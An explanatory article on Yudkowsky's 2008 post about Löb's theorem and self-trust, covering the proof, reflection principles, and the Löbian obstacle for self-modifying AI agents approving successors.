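# Yudkowsky's "You Provably Can't Trust Yourself": Löb's theorem and self-trust

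## Löb's theorem and what it means for a system to trust itself

"You Provably Can't Trust Yourself" is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published on 19 August 2008. He argues that a reasoner should accept a conclusion because it followed from specific, trustworthy rules, and never merely because the reasoner reached it. The "provably" in the title refers to Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

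### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

The post, like most textbooks, uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms govern addition, multiplication and the step from each number to the next. They also include induction, the principle that a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and carries over from each number to the next. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. The most important rule here is modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A machine can check whether a given list is a proof.

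PA has symbols for numbers but no symbol for "proof". Kurt Gödel got around this in 1931 by assigning a code number to every sentence and every list of sentences. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation on code numbers, and PA can represent any such calculation. So for every sentence φ, there is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when some number codes a proof of φ. Logicians write this sentence as □φ, read "box phi". The box always refers to proofs in a particular system, which in what follows is PA.

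Take φ to be "2 + 2 = 4", a sentence about numbers. "φ is true" is a claim about that sentence, and PA has no general way to express such claims, because no arithmetical formula picks out the codes of all and only the true sentences. PA can express "φ is provable", written □φ, and "it is provable that φ is provable", written □□φ, which is a claim about proofs of □φ. *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (Boolos 1994) begins with a similar series of proofs about proofs. All of these claims hold for 2 + 2 = 4, which makes them easy to confuse. But if PA proves only truths, then some true sentences are not provable in PA, since Gödel's first incompleteness theorem supplies one.

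A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if it proves only sentences that are true of the natural numbers, which is a stronger property. The soundness schema for a system S consists of the sentence "if φ is provable in S, then φ" for each sentence φ. For PA, these are the sentences □φ → φ, where the arrow means "if ... then". The schema needs infinitely many sentences because PA has no truth formula that would let a single sentence cover every φ. Logicians call such a schema a reflection principle.

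For the post's purposes, self-trust means accepting in general that whatever one concludes is true, rather than accepting each conclusion on its own grounds. The closest formal equivalent would be a system's proof of its own soundness schema. One might well expect PA to prove its own schema, since every instance looks like a platitude.

### Henkin's question and Löb's answer

Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that PA, if consistent, cannot prove it. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that expresses its own provability. Can PA prove it, or can PA neither prove nor refute it? Intuition is little help, because the sentence is true if it is provable and false if it is unprovable, and neither possibility contradicts itself.

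Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), describe a simpler version of his construction that Henkin suggested. Replacing "is provable" with "is provable or is this very sentence" produces a trivially provable sentence, while replacing it with "is provable and is not this very sentence" produces one that PA refutes. Both formulas apply to exactly the provable sentences, but Henkin objected in a review that they express something other than provability and that the question about the ordinary formula was still open.

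Martin Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, settled it: the sentence is provable. An earlier version of his paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general form that now bears Löb's name. The referee, as Henkin later confirmed to Visser, was Henkin. The general result is this:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C.

The same holds for any system that contains PA and whose axioms a machine can recognise, provided □ stands for provability in that system. Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H, so PA proves □H → H and therefore proves H.

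The converse is trivial, since a system that proves C also proves any conditional that ends in "then C". So PA proves "if PA proves C, then C" exactly when it proves C. For example, if PA is sound, it does not prove 1 + 2 = 5, so the conditional "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" is true because its first half is false. But PA cannot prove this conditional unless it also proves 1 + 2 = 5. Nor does this give a shortcut to hard theorems, since a proof in PA of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" would already yield a proof of the conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

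### The proof

The proof needs three facts about the box, known as the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first version in 1939, and Löb simplified it.

- Boxing: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- Distribution: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Double boxing: PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Boxing holds because a proof of φ has a code number, and PA can carry out the calculation that checks it. Distribution holds because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can be joined, with ψ added as the last line, to give a proof of ψ, and PA can describe that operation. Double boxing is the argument for boxing carried out inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages according to the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*. Boxing means that if φ is a theorem, so is □φ, but it does not make φ → □φ a theorem.

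The other ingredient is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → C, that is, to "if L is provable, then C". PA has no expression meaning "this sentence", so Löb used substitution to make L refer to itself. He started with the formula "if the result of putting the number a for the variable in the formula with code a is provable, then C". This formula has its own code number, say f. Putting f for a gives L, which is about the result of putting f for the variable in the formula with code f. That result is L itself. This construction does not assume that L is true or provable.

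The ten lines below follow the layout of *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which Yudkowsky posted on 17 August 2008, two days before the post on self-trust. Every line is a theorem of PA if PA proves □C → C.

1. □L ↔ □(□L → C). PA proves L equivalent to □L → C, so by boxing and distribution it also proves that if either has a proof, so does the other.
2. □C → C. This is the hypothesis.
3. □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C). This is an instance of distribution.
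4. □L → (□□L → □C). Lines 1 and 3 give this.
5. □L → □□L. This is double boxing.
6. □L → □C. By lines 4 and 5, a proof of L would bring with it a proof of "if L is provable, then C" and a proof that L is provable, and the two combine into a proof of C.
7. □L → C. Line 6 leads from □L to □C, and the hypothesis leads on from □C to C.
8. □(□L → C). Line 7 is a theorem of PA, so boxing applies to it.
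9. □L. By line 1, line 8 amounts to this.
10. C. Lines 7 and 9 give C by modus ponens.

The argument is modeled on an old paradox. Let S be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, and since we have assumed S is true, Santa Claus exists. This proves that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's paper ends with the same paradox for an arbitrary sentence A, and he remarks that the paradox never uses the word "not".

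PA avoids the paradox because L is about provability, whereas S is about truth. In English, S follows immediately from "S is true". In PA, assuming □L yields only □C (line 6), and getting from "C is provable" to C requires the hypothesis in line 2. Granting PA that step for a given C supplies the only thing the paradox's argument was missing.

The proof relies only on the three conditions, not on any other meaning of the box. A formula expressing truth would satisfy them and would also satisfy □φ → φ for every φ, so PA would prove every sentence. This is one way to see why a consistent PA has no truth formula.

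### When C is a contradiction

Let C be ⊥, a contradiction such as "0 is not equal to 0". The instance □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to "not □⊥", the arithmetical sentence expressing that PA is consistent. If PA proves this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The same reasoning shows that if PA is consistent, it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA, not even 2 + 2 = 5. Suppose PA proves that some sentence C is unprovable in PA. Then it also proves □C → C, because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, and so by Löb's theorem it proves C. By boxing, it then proves □C, which contradicts its proof that C is unprovable. Boolos says that if mathematics is "not a lot of bunk", no claim of the form "claim X can't be proved" can be proved.

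Gödel saw early that a consistent system like PA cannot prove the whole soundness schema. In a 1933 paper, which Halbach and Visser quote, he observed that a system proving the schema would prove its own consistency. That left open whether PA could prove the schema for some large and useful class of sentences. Löb ruled this out by showing that PA proves the schema only for sentences it already proves.

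A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. Consistency also guarantees little about truth. For example, we can add to PA the axiom □⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem implies that the enlarged system is consistent too, but it is unsound because its new axiom is false.

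### A proof that 2 = 1

Yudkowsky ended the *Cartoon Guide* with a puzzle. The deduction theorem, a basic result about formal logic, states that if adding an assumption H to a system makes F provable, then the original system proves H → F. Löb's theorem looks like a licence to pass from □C → C to C. So let □C → C play the part of H and C the part of F, and out comes, for every C,

(□C → C) → C.

By elementary logic, (X → Y) → Y implies "if not X, then Y". So if C is not provable, C is true. There is no proof that 2 = 1, so 2 = 1.

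The displayed formula is false for this C. A truth table shows that it is equivalent to "C is provable or C is true", and "2 = 1" is neither if PA is sound. So the mistake comes earlier, in the use of the deduction theorem. That theorem requires a proof of C in PA + (□C → C), which is PA with the conditional added as an assumption. Löb's theorem establishes only that if PA by itself proves the conditional, then PA by itself proves C, so it doesn't supply the required proof.

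Yudkowsky wanted a more exact diagnosis that named a step in the ten-line proof. If □C → C is an added assumption instead of a theorem, lines 1 to 7 still hold, because every line except line 2, the assumption itself, is either a theorem of PA or follows by ordinary logic. Step 8 fails because it puts line 7 inside PA's box, where only theorems of PA can go. Line 7 now depends on the assumption, so PA plus the assumption proves □L → C, but this doesn't show that PA alone does.

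If we changed the box to mean provability in the enlarged system, and changed the sentence L to match, step 8 would be valid but line 7 would fail. Line 6 would give "C is provable in the enlarged system", while the assumption only lets us infer C from "C is provable in PA". To repair line 7 as well, the assumption would have to let us infer C from its provability in the enlarged system, which includes the assumption itself.

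Some readers of the post complained that the error lay in misusing a theorem, and that no step of a valid proof could be to blame. Larry D'Anna, one of the two commenters who found step 8, replied in the discussion below the *Cartoon Guide* that both descriptions are correct. Professionals have made the same mistake. In *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, Hakli and Negri (2010) examine published claims that the deduction theorem fails in logics with a box. They trace the supposed failure to applying the rule "from A, infer □A" to assumptions. If the box means "necessarily", the unrestricted rule turns "suppose it is raining" into "it is necessarily raining". If the rule is restricted to what has been derived without assumptions, the deduction theorem holds in its usual form.

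PA does prove □(□C → C) → □C, with both sides boxed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. For "2 = 1", this gives only the harmless statement that if PA proves itself reliable about 2 = 1, then PA proves 2 = 1.

### Soundness without a proof of it

The *Cartoon Guide* opens with the claim that "a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". This is right if "assert" means proving every instance of the system's own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, any system containing PA that did so would prove every φ. The theorem gives no reason to think that PA is unsound or to doubt what it proves. A system may well be sound, in which case every instance of its schema is true, including the ones it cannot prove.

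Löb's theorem doesn't prevent one system from proving that another is sound. Standard set theory proves that whatever PA proves is true of the natural numbers. PA+1 is PA with every instance of PA's soundness schema added as an axiom, so it proves them all trivially. Neither system, if consistent, can prove every instance of its own soundness schema.

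## The argument of the 2008 post

### The puzzle

Yudkowsky (2008), in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, begins with an argument that seems to turn a sound system into a worthless one:

1. PA seems sound. Nobody has found a sentence that PA proves and that is false of the natural numbers.
2. First-order logic, the logic that PA's proofs use, seems never to lead from true premises to a false conclusion.
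3. So it should be safe to add to PA, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ". If PA is sound, these axioms are true, and logic will derive only truths from them.
4. But by Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" also proves φ. The enlarged system proves this conditional for every φ, so it proves every sentence, including 2 = 1.

The mistake is in step 4, where "provable" changes its meaning. Löb's theorem applies to a system S only when S proves "if φ is provable in S, then φ". The enlarged system proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", but it has more axioms than PA, so this conditional is not about provability in the enlarged system. PA proves the conditional only when it also proves φ. So Löb's theorem can't be used to show that either system proves everything.

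Yudkowsky calls the enlarged system PA+1. He contrasts it with Self-PA, which has the axioms of PA plus "if Self-PA proves φ, then φ" for every φ. In his metaphor, PA+1 trusts PA, while Self-PA trusts itself. He expects the objection that PA already "believes" whatever it proves, so PA+1 only makes this explicit. He answers that PA and PA+1 prove different things.

### Writing down Self-PA

The definition of Self-PA looks circular, since its axioms mention Self-PA. A commenter on the post asked how to construct such a system rigorously in the language of PA. Another answered with the kind of self-reference that produces the sentence L in Löb's proof. There is a sentence Φ that PA proves equivalent to "PA + Φ is consistent". The theory T = PA + Φ has Φ as an axiom, so it proves its own consistency.

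T's added axiom asserts only that T is consistent, which is weaker than asserting that T is sound, but it still makes T inconsistent. "T is consistent" is equivalent to "if T proves ⊥, then ⊥", so by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥, and therefore every other sentence, including every instance of its own soundness schema.

We can also build the whole schema in from the start. A program can list the axioms of PA and, for every φ, the sentence "if the system whose axioms this program lists proves φ, then φ". The program can refer to its own code, just as L refers to its own code number. The resulting system is Self-PA. One of its axioms is "if Self-PA proves 2 = 1, then 2 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it proves 2 = 1. It also contains PA, which proves that 2 is not 1, so Self-PA is inconsistent.

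So Self-PA derives falsehoods only because some of its premises are false. The axiom about 2 = 1 is false, because Self-PA proves 2 = 1. The sentence Φ is also false, and PA refutes it, since adding Φ to PA produces a contradiction. Yudkowsky's own explanation is that we have long experience with PA but none with Self-PA, which misleadingly resembles PA.

### Why PA comes out unharmed

Some readers take the post to show that PA is untrustworthy. In 2023 a user of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the post, asked about this in *Why do the Sequences say that "Löb's Theorem shows ..."?* (the Sequences are Yudkowsky's collected posts from those years). In the discussion, the user objected that if Löb's theorem showed that we can't fully trust PA, we couldn't fully trust Löb's theorem either.

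Löb's theorem does not prove that "No system can prove only things which are true," as a commenter on a later LessWrong rerun of the post noted, so the objection fails. The ten-line proof also does not assume that everything PA proves is true. The same commenter wondered whether self-trust is part of the theorem or an extra assumption. It is an extra assumption, included in Self-PA's axioms but not in PA's.

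### What PA+1 adds

One axiom of PA+1 is "if PA proves ⊥, then ⊥". This amounts to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. Yudkowsky also describes the difference between PA and PA+1 in terms of nonstandard models, which are structures that satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA+1 excludes the models in which one of these extra elements passes PA's test for coding a proof of a contradiction.

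PA+1 also has the axiom "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". Since PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, it also proves that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, and so that PA remains consistent when we add "PA is consistent" as an axiom. The same argument applies to the resulting system, and we can repeat it any finite number of times. But PA+1 does not prove the consistency of the system that contains all the axioms added this way. This follows from a theorem of Goryachev's that appears in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023).

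The phrase "whatever PA proves is true" also covers two schemas of different strength. PA+1 uses the schema that logicians call local reflection, which has one axiom for each sentence. Uniform reflection allows free variables, so for each formula φ(x) it has the axiom "for every number n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)". *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes uniform reflection as better behaved.

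Goodstein sequences show the difference. Each starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written that way too, so that 4 becomes 2². The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1, which turns 4 into 3³ − 1 = 26. The next step writes the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and the sequence continues this way until it reaches 0. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits.

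Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces the base at each stage with the infinite ordinal ω. The resulting ordinals get smaller at every step, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this result. Cheng (2024), in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness*, notes that PA does prove the result equivalent to uniform reflection restricted to Σ₁ sentences, which say that some number passes a test a machine can carry out.

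Let G(n) be the sentence "the sequence starting from n reaches 0". PA proves G(0), G(1), G(2) and so on, each separately. It also proves the general statement "for every n, PA proves G(n)". Uniform reflection then gives "for every n, G(n)", which is Goodstein's theorem. The single-sentence schema gives only "if PA proves G(0), then G(0)", "if PA proves G(1), then G(1)" and so on, and these lead to sentences that PA already proves.

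If PA is sound, no use of the single-sentence schema can prove Goodstein's result. Suppose PA+1 did prove it. The proof would use only finitely many instances of the schema, each of which is either a theorem of PA or follows from a true sentence of the form "PA does not prove φ". Let U be the conjunction of the true sentences needed, so that PA + U proves Goodstein's result. Sentences of this form are Π₁, meaning they state that every number passes some mechanical test. According to *On Shavrukov's non-isomorphism theorem for diagonalizable algebras* (2021), uniform reflection for Σ₁ sentences is equivalent to the consistency of the system together with all true Π₁ sentences. So PA + U would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. But PA is sound and U is true, so PA + U is sound and therefore consistent.

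The post's argument works with either schema, because both are about PA and neither is about the system that results from adding them.

### Three calculators and a piece of advice

Yudkowsky illustrates the three systems with three calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first calculator, which stands for PA, adds the numbers and displays 5. The second, which stands for Self-PA, works out the answer to "What do I display when someone presses 2 + 3?" Any answer is correct, even 54, because displaying 54 makes it correct. The third, which stands for PA+1, works out what the first calculator displays, perhaps by simulating its transistors, so it also displays 5. The third calculator shows that there is nothing wrong with a calculator reasoning about calculators, as long as the correct answer doesn't depend on its own display.

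The comparison between the calculators and the theories is inexact in two ways. The third calculator gives the same answers as the first, whereas PA+1 proves sentences that PA can't. And nothing determines what the second calculator displays, whereas Löb's theorem implies that Self-PA proves every sentence. The intuition that a self-referring question could go either way also made Henkin's question look open.

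Yudkowsky then turns to people, writing, "Don't trust thoughts because you think them, but because they obey specific trustworthy rules." He says that for any belief, one should be able to point to a specific argument within some framework, and never have to say "I believe because I believe".

The formal model for this advice is the difference between using a framework and vouching for it. For any particular number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". A machine can check whether n codes such a proof. If it does, PA proves φ and therefore the conditional. If it doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. But PA generally doesn't prove "if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ", which would also cover proofs nobody has produced. This limitation is less serious than it may seem, because if PA is sound and proves that φ has a proof,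 then such a proof exists and a long enough search will find it.

Yudkowsky's advice goes beyond the mathematics, which covers only the three systems and what they prove. He acknowledges this, writing that the mathematics suggests the advice "by analogy" and that the human lesson is "pleasingly analogous to a precise truth of mathematics". He thinks the distinction between trusting a fixed framework and trusting oneself matters "even if Löb turns out not to apply directly". The word "provably" in his title is therefore stronger than the claim he makes in the text.

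He also gives a possible counterexample. Induction, in the everyday sense of expecting the future to resemble the past, has worked so far, and by induction this is a reason to keep using it. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is also among his reasons for endorsing Occam's razor. Both seem to support themselves in much the way he warns against. Yudkowsky reports that he has failed to prove this inconsistent and adds, "I suspect it may be valid." If it is, some self-endorsement is harmless and the advice needs an exception. He admits that people can always ask why they should trust their framework, and that they can ask the same about any deeper framework they name.

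### Does accepting PA commit anyone to its soundness?

Yudkowsky suggests that PA "implicitly" trusts PA, while PA+1 explicitly trusts PA. Logicians have long debated a similar idea about the people who accept PA, rather than PA itself.

In 1939 Alan Turing studied the effect of strengthening a system by adding a principle that expresses trust in it, then strengthening the result in the same way, and so on. After all the finite stages, one can combine their theorems and continue from there. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that, with uniform reflection as the added principle, some progressions of this kind eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. But going beyond the finite stages requires choosing how to describe the infinite ones to a machine, and choosing well can require as much knowledge as the progression was meant to supply. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to these progressions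 because the principle added at each stage expresses trust only in earlier stages.

Feferman later described the stronger systems as acceptable to anyone who accepts the starting one. Nicolai and Piazza explain that, on his view, accepting a system commits one to statements that the system cannot prove. The obvious argument for this is that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so everything it proves is true. Anyone who gives this argument has already accepted more than PA, because the argument uses a general notion of truth, which PA cannot express.

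The philosopher Walter Dean objected in *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015) that some well-established positions give a person reason to accept a system without also accepting its soundness. Daniel Isaacson, for example, holds that PA captures exactly the truths we can recognise from our understanding of the natural numbers alone. Someone who accepts PA on that ground can decline to accept its soundness schema without contradicting themselves, because the schema proves statements that PA does not prove.

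Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai defend the commitment without appealing to truth, and summarise their argument in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023). They rely on two principles. The first is roughly that if a very weak arithmetic can verify that two sets of axioms are equivalent, accepting either carries the same commitments. The second is roughly that if each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is recognisably an axiom, accepting the axioms commits one to "for every n, φ(n)". For each particular n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", so we can add all these sentences to its axioms without changing what it proves. By the second principle, accepting the enlarged set of axioms commits one to the generalisation over n. The same reasoning with free variables gives uniform reflection.

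This makes the disagreement precise, but I doubt it would move someone who shares Isaacson's view.

Such a person can reject the second principle, since PA does not supply the step from the instances to the generalisation. In *Reflecting on believability*, Głowacki and Łełyk (2024) examine another approach, Cezary Cieśliński's, which uses a formal notion of believability. They prefer it to its main rivals but conclude that in its current form it can't do everything its supporters want.

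"PA implicitly trusts PA" can therefore mean that proofs in PA use PA's axioms and rules, which is trivially true and is all the post's argument requires. It can also mean that anyone who accepts PA must also accept PA+1, which is contested. Even if they must, this commits them to PA+1 and its successors in Turing's progression but never to Self-PA.

### What the post was for

The post belongs to a series on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Yudkowsky had described morality as a "computation", then as an "abstracted idealized dynamic", and felt neither description had worked. Readers kept confusing "do the right thing", "do the human thing" and "do my own thing". He thought practice with PA, PA+1 and Self-PA had taught him to distinguish such things.

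In the analogy, a moral argument corresponds to a proof in PA. A person who helps a stranger because the stranger is in pain acts on a particular consideration, just as a proof starts from particular axioms. The person does not also need the premise "whatever I prefer is right", which would be a general licence like Self-PA's axioms. Yudkowsky's sequel, "No License To Be Human" (20 August 2008), applies this to humanity as a whole. He says that he has a human moral framework, but that the fact that an act is the human thing to do does not license it.

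One commenter replied that the posts on Löb's theorem had added no credibility to the claim that human morality is preferable because it is "h-right", meaning right by the human standard. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would do better to state human values as a preference and be an "out-of-the-closet-relativist".

The analogy shows that one can reason within a framework without claiming that the framework is right because one uses it, but it doesn't show which framework to use. Consider PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Its proofs are as specific as PA's, and it has no axiom stating that what it proves is true, yet some of its theorems are false. We can call it mistaken because the natural numbers provide a standard independent of both systems. The relativist disputes whether ethics has any such standard.

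Another commenter pointed out that PA's axioms stay the same however many theorems one proves, whereas on Yudkowsky's account, people's values determine which moral arguments they accept, and those arguments can change their values. The commenter suspected that the same person might end up with different moralities depending on which arguments they heard. Yudkowsky wrote later in the discussion that he had never said that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome.

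## From self-trust to trusting a successor

The 2008 post does not discuss self-modifying AI, but *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, posted two days earlier, says in one parenthesis that being unable to trust a proof system just like one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". Yudkowsky drew the cartoon with Marcello Herreshoff, and in June 2013 they released a long paper on that issue, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Yudkowsky's LessWrong announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, does not mention "You Provably Can't Trust Yourself". For background, it refers readers to a series on truth and logic that he wrote after the 2008 post.

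The paper repeats the step from PA to PA+1 to build a hierarchy of theories, each containing the soundness schema for the one below. Yudkowsky's 2008 post held PA up as a model because PA does not, in general, count a proof that φ is provable as a proof of φ, but in 2013 he and Herreshoff treat the same limitation as an apparent defect in how an agent reflects on itself.

The limitation matters little for a system that only proves theorems, since the system can keep searching for the proof itself. But an agent that hands its work to another agent has to decide whether to trust that agent before it has found its proofs.

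### The Löbian obstacle

A successor is an agent that another agent builds. An agent that changes its own code counts as building a successor that replaces it. An agent tiles if it approves successors that make decisions the same way it does, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose agent A1 has a goal and acts only on proofs. It is considering whether to build A0, which has the same goal and the same rule for acting.

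1. A1 takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves the goal. Building A0 is an action, so A1 needs a proof that building A0 achieves the goal.
2. By examining A0's code, A1 can prove that A0 will take an action b only after finding a proof that b achieves the goal.
3. So A1 knows that for every action b that A0 takes, A0's theory proves "b achieves the goal".
4. What A1 needs is that every action b that A0 takes does achieve the goal.
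5. To get from line 3 to line 4, A1 needs "if A0's theory proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal", for every b that A0 might take. These are instances of the soundness schema for A0's theory.
6. If A0's theory is also A1's theory, then by Löb's theorem A1 can prove such an instance only if it can already prove that b achieves the goal.

The Löbian obstacle is therefore that A1 could justify A0 in this way only if it could already prove that every action available to A0, including the stupid ones, achieves the goal.

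Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a version that compares actions by expected utility. Their agent has a default policy, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that proposes alternatives. The agent follows a proposal only if it comes with a valid proof that the action does at least as well as the default. The agent's designers can easily justify this design because they believe what the theory proves, and the agent either takes the default action or has a proof that its action is at least as good. The agent can't use the same argument to justify a successor of the same design, because the argument relies on the theory's soundness. If the agent could prove the instance of the schema that it needs, it could also prove that every possible action does at least as well as the successor's default, which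 would make the default the worst policy available.

### Why trust runs out

A1 could check A0's proofs, but it would have to check every one. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver considers a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine learns only that A is provable. To accept A itself, the machine has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

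That is tedious but possible for an assistant. A successor that acts on its own, however, will find its proofs later, in circumstances its builder has not observed. And if A1 could work out exactly what A0 would do, A0 could hardly be smarter than A1. The 2013 paper therefore requires that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions, and calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In the formal model, A1 may prove things about "every action that A0 takes" but does not get a list of those actions. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, introduced a paper that calls the wider problem "Vingean reflection".

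The straightforward way around Löb's theorem is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later theory add the soundness schema for the previous one. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this allows seven rewrites. The seventh successor uses ZFC, so it can't approve another successor this way.

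Starting from a stronger theory can lengthen the chain of successors, but the chain still ends. We can extend the ladder past all the finite stages to a theory numbered ω, but an agent using that theory still has to choose a finite stage for its successor. The stages are numbered by ordinals, and each successor's stage is lower than the last. As in Goodstein's proof, a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever.

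Each step down the ladder also reduces what an agent can prove. If the ladder starts from PA and uses the form of the schema that allows variables, an agent one rung above PA can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its successor, which uses PA itself, cannot.

### The button that nobody presses

The obvious remedy, letting the agent's theory include its own soundness schema, makes the theory inconsistent, as happened with Self-PA. Fallenstein and Soares also describe the problem using little formal logic.

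In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button pressed at some point and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting again is fine because the button will still get pressed. The agent assumes its proofs are right, so it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases and that it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

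An agent that uses ZFC can't argue this way because it can't get from "I will have proved that the button gets pressed" to "the button gets pressed", so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The 2008 verdict holds up rather well on this point. PA's limitation looks like a defect when the successor's reasoning is sound, but it also stops a line of agents from passing a task along forever.

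### What else the agent should be able to do

The 2013 paper wants agents that can approve successors indefinitely without losing mathematical strength. The gap between "provable" and "true" causes trouble elsewhere too, and Weaver sets out several cases, most of them adapted from the paper:

- **Other reasoners.** An agent should be able to act on the news that a machine using the agent's own system has proved A.
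- **Its own future reasoning.** An agent may have a short proof that A is provable when the proof of A itself is too long to write out. It should be able to act on A anyway.
- **Quantified belief.** If an agent has proved "for every n, I can prove A(n)", it should be able to conclude "for every n, A(n)".

The designers can easily fix the first two cases by letting a proof of "A is provable" permit any action that a proof of A would permit. The fix fails for quantified belief, because "for every n, A(n) is provable" doesn't imply that "for every n, A(n)" is provable. It also fails if the agent proves only "A is true or A is provable". A proof of either alternative would permit the action, but the agent may be unable to prove either one.

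The designers also can't tell the agent to ignore the words "is provable". PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

### Herreshoff's infinite descent

The 2013 paper offers two partial repairs. Herreshoff's replaces a theory that contains the soundness schema for a weaker one with an endless sequence of theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, each of which contains PA and the soundness schema for the next. No theory contains its own schema, and the sequence has no last member, so an agent that uses T0 can approve a successor that uses T1, and so on forever.

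In this simple form the theories are inconsistent. They differ only in their numbering, so T0 can prove that any contradiction derivable in T0 is also derivable in T1, by adding one to every index in the proof. T0 also proves that T1 is consistent. T0 therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

Herreshoff blocked this argument by attaching a condition to the schema. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is set theory without the axiom of choice. The new axioms of theory number n are

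ψ(n) → (if theory number n + 1 proves φ, then φ), for every φ.

If ZF is consistent, PA proves each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on by a mechanical check, so each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. But T0 would need the general statement "for every n, ψ(n)" to shift its proofs up the sequence. That statement means that ZF is consistent, and PA can't prove it.

The argument that T0 is consistent starts by assuming that T0 proves a contradiction. Then one of its axioms must be false, and it can only be one of the new ones, so ψ(0) is true and T1 proves something false. The same reasoning applies to T1, then to T2, and so on, so every ψ(n) is true and ZF is consistent. A theory only slightly stronger than PA can carry out this reasoning. So if T0 were inconsistent, that theory could check the contradiction and prove that ZF is consistent, which it is far too weak to do if ZF is in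 fact consistent.

Löb's theorem implies that every theory in the sequence proves a false theorem, that ZF is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent". Suppose PA proves C. Then every theory in the sequence also proves C, so theory n proves that theory n + 1 proves that ZF is inconsistent. If ψ(n) holds, theory n can conclude that ZF is inconsistent. If ψ(n) fails, then n codes a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is inconsistent. Theory n therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent in either case. This holds for every n, which is what C states. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves C, then C". By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

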